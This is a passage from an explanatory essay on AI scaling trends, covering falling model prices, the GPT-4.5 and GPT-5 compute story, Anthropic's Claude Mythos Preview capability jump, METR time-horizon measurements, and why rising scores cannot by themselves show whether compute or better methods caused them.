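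*The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in cost to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms together. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Competition may explain some of this pattern. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals catch up. The price then falls even if the technology has not improved.

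Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline over 2025 and 2026, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. A gap between the two estimates is expected because Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model that reached each score, while Zhu estimated the average change across the market. Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Dropping benchmarks that models may have seen in training barely affected the ranking of models but changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points.

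| Estimate | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | Training compute for a given score | About 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Price per token | About 2-fold |
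| Zhu, per completed task | Price the buyer pays | No longer falling |

The first figure is the 7.5-fold gain spread over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The final row differs from the one above it because reasoning models write many more tokens. According to Zhu, token use per task grew faster than the price per token fell. A buyer who always moves to the newest reasoning model may therefore save nothing, even as the abilities of last year's models become much cheaper.

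## What the largest models of 2024 to 2026 show

In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their newest and largest models were falling short of expectations. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, collected the accounts in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google had put more data and computing power into the next Gemini, but the model was improving more slowly than the company expected. Anthropic had postponed Claude 3.5 Opus, which was weaker than the company expected for its size and cost. Good web text that developers hadn't already used was also becoming hard to find, and synthetic text had made Orion too similar to earlier models.

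Laboratory leaders disagreed about what this meant. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that there was no wall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that it could happen at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads a laboratory called Safe Superintelligence, called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery". But he also said that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever. This is close to what Branwen called the weak scaling hypothesis, in which researchers have to find the right components and compute then improves them.

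### What was wrong with GPT-4.5

A disappointing model could mean that the scaling law had failed, that developers had stopped adding compute, or that each tenfold increase in compute had become less useful.

The 2024 accounts provide little evidence about the scaling law, because the law predicts loss and the employees were describing how capable the models seemed. A model can reach the predicted loss and still disappoint its funders. Orion's slow improvement late in training is also unsurprising. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, going from a quarter of the training tokens to all of them removes only about 40% of the error due to limited data, and none of the error due to limited model size.

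OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it underwhelming. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

But people were comparing GPT-4.5 with models that had come from much larger increases in compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. For GPT-4.5 it was aiming for "another 10x jump", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in *GPT 4.5*. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should bring half the improvement of a hundredfold one.

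*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* checks whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as expected from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024. Their training methods were presumably similar, so the paper uses the differences in their benchmark scores to estimate the returns to pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the scores predicted by applying those returns to GPT-4.

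The comparison is decent evidence that returns to extra compute hadn't collapsed, but weaker evidence that they had held steady, because OpenAI had about two years to improve its methods and data between the two models. If those improvements contributed to GPT-4.5's scores, the extra compute contributed less than the comparison suggests.

Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 appeared inefficient, but this result depends on their assumption that the model used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be closer to 10^26 FLOP.

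Training compute stopped growing quickly in only some models, and the models with the most compute often didn't have the best scores. Epoch AI calculates that the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, yet most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and still didn't clearly beat its rivals.

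One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years would require ten times more capacity each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic.

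The other reason was that reasoning training offered improvements similar to those from a tenfold increase in pretraining, for much less money. Such an increase in pretraining may still have helped as much as it had before.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute.

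Epoch AI uses round numbers to illustrate its estimate of a roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new reasoning techniques could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. But trying out post-training methods takes more time and compute on a larger model, and collecting suitable practice material also takes time. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, which gave OpenAI a reason not to wait another year. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI therefore scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

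Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that many testers considered the model an incremental improvement. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had included no very large jumps, despite bigger training runs and much more reinforcement learning.

GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than its predecessor's, which suggests that an advance at the frontier doesn't always need a larger run. This doesn't show that OpenAI could do without more compute. Its projected spending on research and development compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and some of that went into finding the methods that let the final run shrink.

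The saving was also hard to repeat, because scaling up post-training adds little to total compute only while post-training is a small part of it, as Ord also argued. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6 to need more of it than GPT-4.5.

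### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a change in the company's rate of progress.

Anthropic measured this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the public index.

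Anthropic then took only the Claude models that had set a new company record, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. It measured acceleration as the later slope divided by the earlier one. Across three breakpoints, this ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide because the slope after the breakpoint depends on very few models. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the index rises by 67 points a year afterwards. With the breakpoint one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, it rises by 29. Before the breakpoint, it rises by about 16 points a year in both cases. A single jump over two months produces a high yearly rate even if no similar jump follows.

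The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line, which rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. This figure is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely and a different selection of benchmarks would have changed its score.

#### What Anthropic said about the cause

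Anthropic wrote that the slope alone does not show why progress sped up. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from earlier AI models. It withheld the details from the public as commercially sensitive but gave external reviewers more information.

Anthropic investigated whether AI had begun to speed up AI research because its safety policy has a threshold for that. The investigation doesn't settle how much of the jump came from compute, because Anthropic's explanation fits two kinds of human discovery. One is a better learning method that works at any size, and the other is a way to make a much larger training run succeed.

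Outside analysts suspected that Mythos Preview had a larger pretraining run. Leaked material described it as the first of a new tier of models, larger than Opus. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had trained it with around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total compute. Josh You had not expected a run of that size until 2027, so if the guess is right, it came early. But the largest training runs would also reach roughly 10^27 FLOP by 2026 if they kept growing at their long-run rate, so the model could have been unusually large for Anthropic but not for the industry.

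Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's training compute, so outsiders can't check these guesses. Compute could explain most of the jump if the run used ten times as much as Opus 4.6, but better methods or data would have to explain much more of it if the run used twice as much.

#### What came after it

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend. We would expect this if size caused the jump, because Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller tier. But Anthropic may also not have had time to apply the new methods to Opus. And if Opus 4.7 was trained partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, as some commentators suspected, its score includes some benefit from the larger model.

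A one-off increase in size should raise the index once and then leave its slope unchanged. By November 2026, there were enough later models to check this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's scores and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit them well, and better than a jump alone.

The scores came from the evaluation group METR, which had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview unless most of AI's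 contribution came later.

Readers can't easily judge between them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Capability has not levelled off

The slowdown that people feared in late 2024 did not happen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to early results and tests how well each predicts later ones. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best predictions came from separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning training. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

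The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

METR measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. This measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

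GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, and METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months.

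The table compares that rate with Greenblatt's earlier estimates.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's original plot, as reported in November 2026 | about 120 days | 8.2-fold |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because METR enlarged its set of tasks after Greenblatt made these estimates, but the direction is clear.

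The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long the tasks take people to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

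Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since GPT-5, because GPT-5 was already past that range.

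A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google found in their internal work, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. Models are also weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Even on tasks that require judgement, though, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

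These objections concern how far the gains extend beyond tasks with checkable answers, and they don't point to a plateau. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, although neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

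### Why a rising trend can't identify its cause

Spending on compute has risen along with the scores. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Methods and data also improved over the same years, and models began to reason for longer, so the parallel rise doesn't show that compute produced the gains.

A little algebra shows the problem. Suppose a developer's score rises by s points a year while its training compute grows by r tenfold increases a year. If each tenfold increase adds k points, and everything else together adds m points a year, then

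s = k·r + m

The trend gives only s, and even if r is known, many combinations of k and m produce the same line. For example, Anthropic's earlier trend was 13.6 points a year. If training compute quadrupled each year, r is 0.6. If a tenfold increase in compute then adds 10 points, compute supplies 6 of the 13.6 points and other improvements supply 7.6. If it adds 22.6 points, compute supplies all 13.6. More years of data wouldn't show which split is right as long as compute and other improvements both kept growing steadily.

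To separate the causes, researchers need models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. Mertens and colleagues used such differences to estimate that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance, but they had to rely on outside guesses of the compute used for closed models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would be a better pair. They came out nine days apart and differed by 4.8 points relative to the old trend. If Anthropic published the compute behind each and confirmed that it had used the same methods and data, researchers could estimate k directly from that gap.

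Even a good estimate of k wouldn't fully separate compute from methods, because developers use compute to find methods, as OpenAI did in its experiments before GPT-5. If METR is right that AI systems now do a significant part of the research at Anthropic, some of the newest methods also depend on the compute that trained earlier models.
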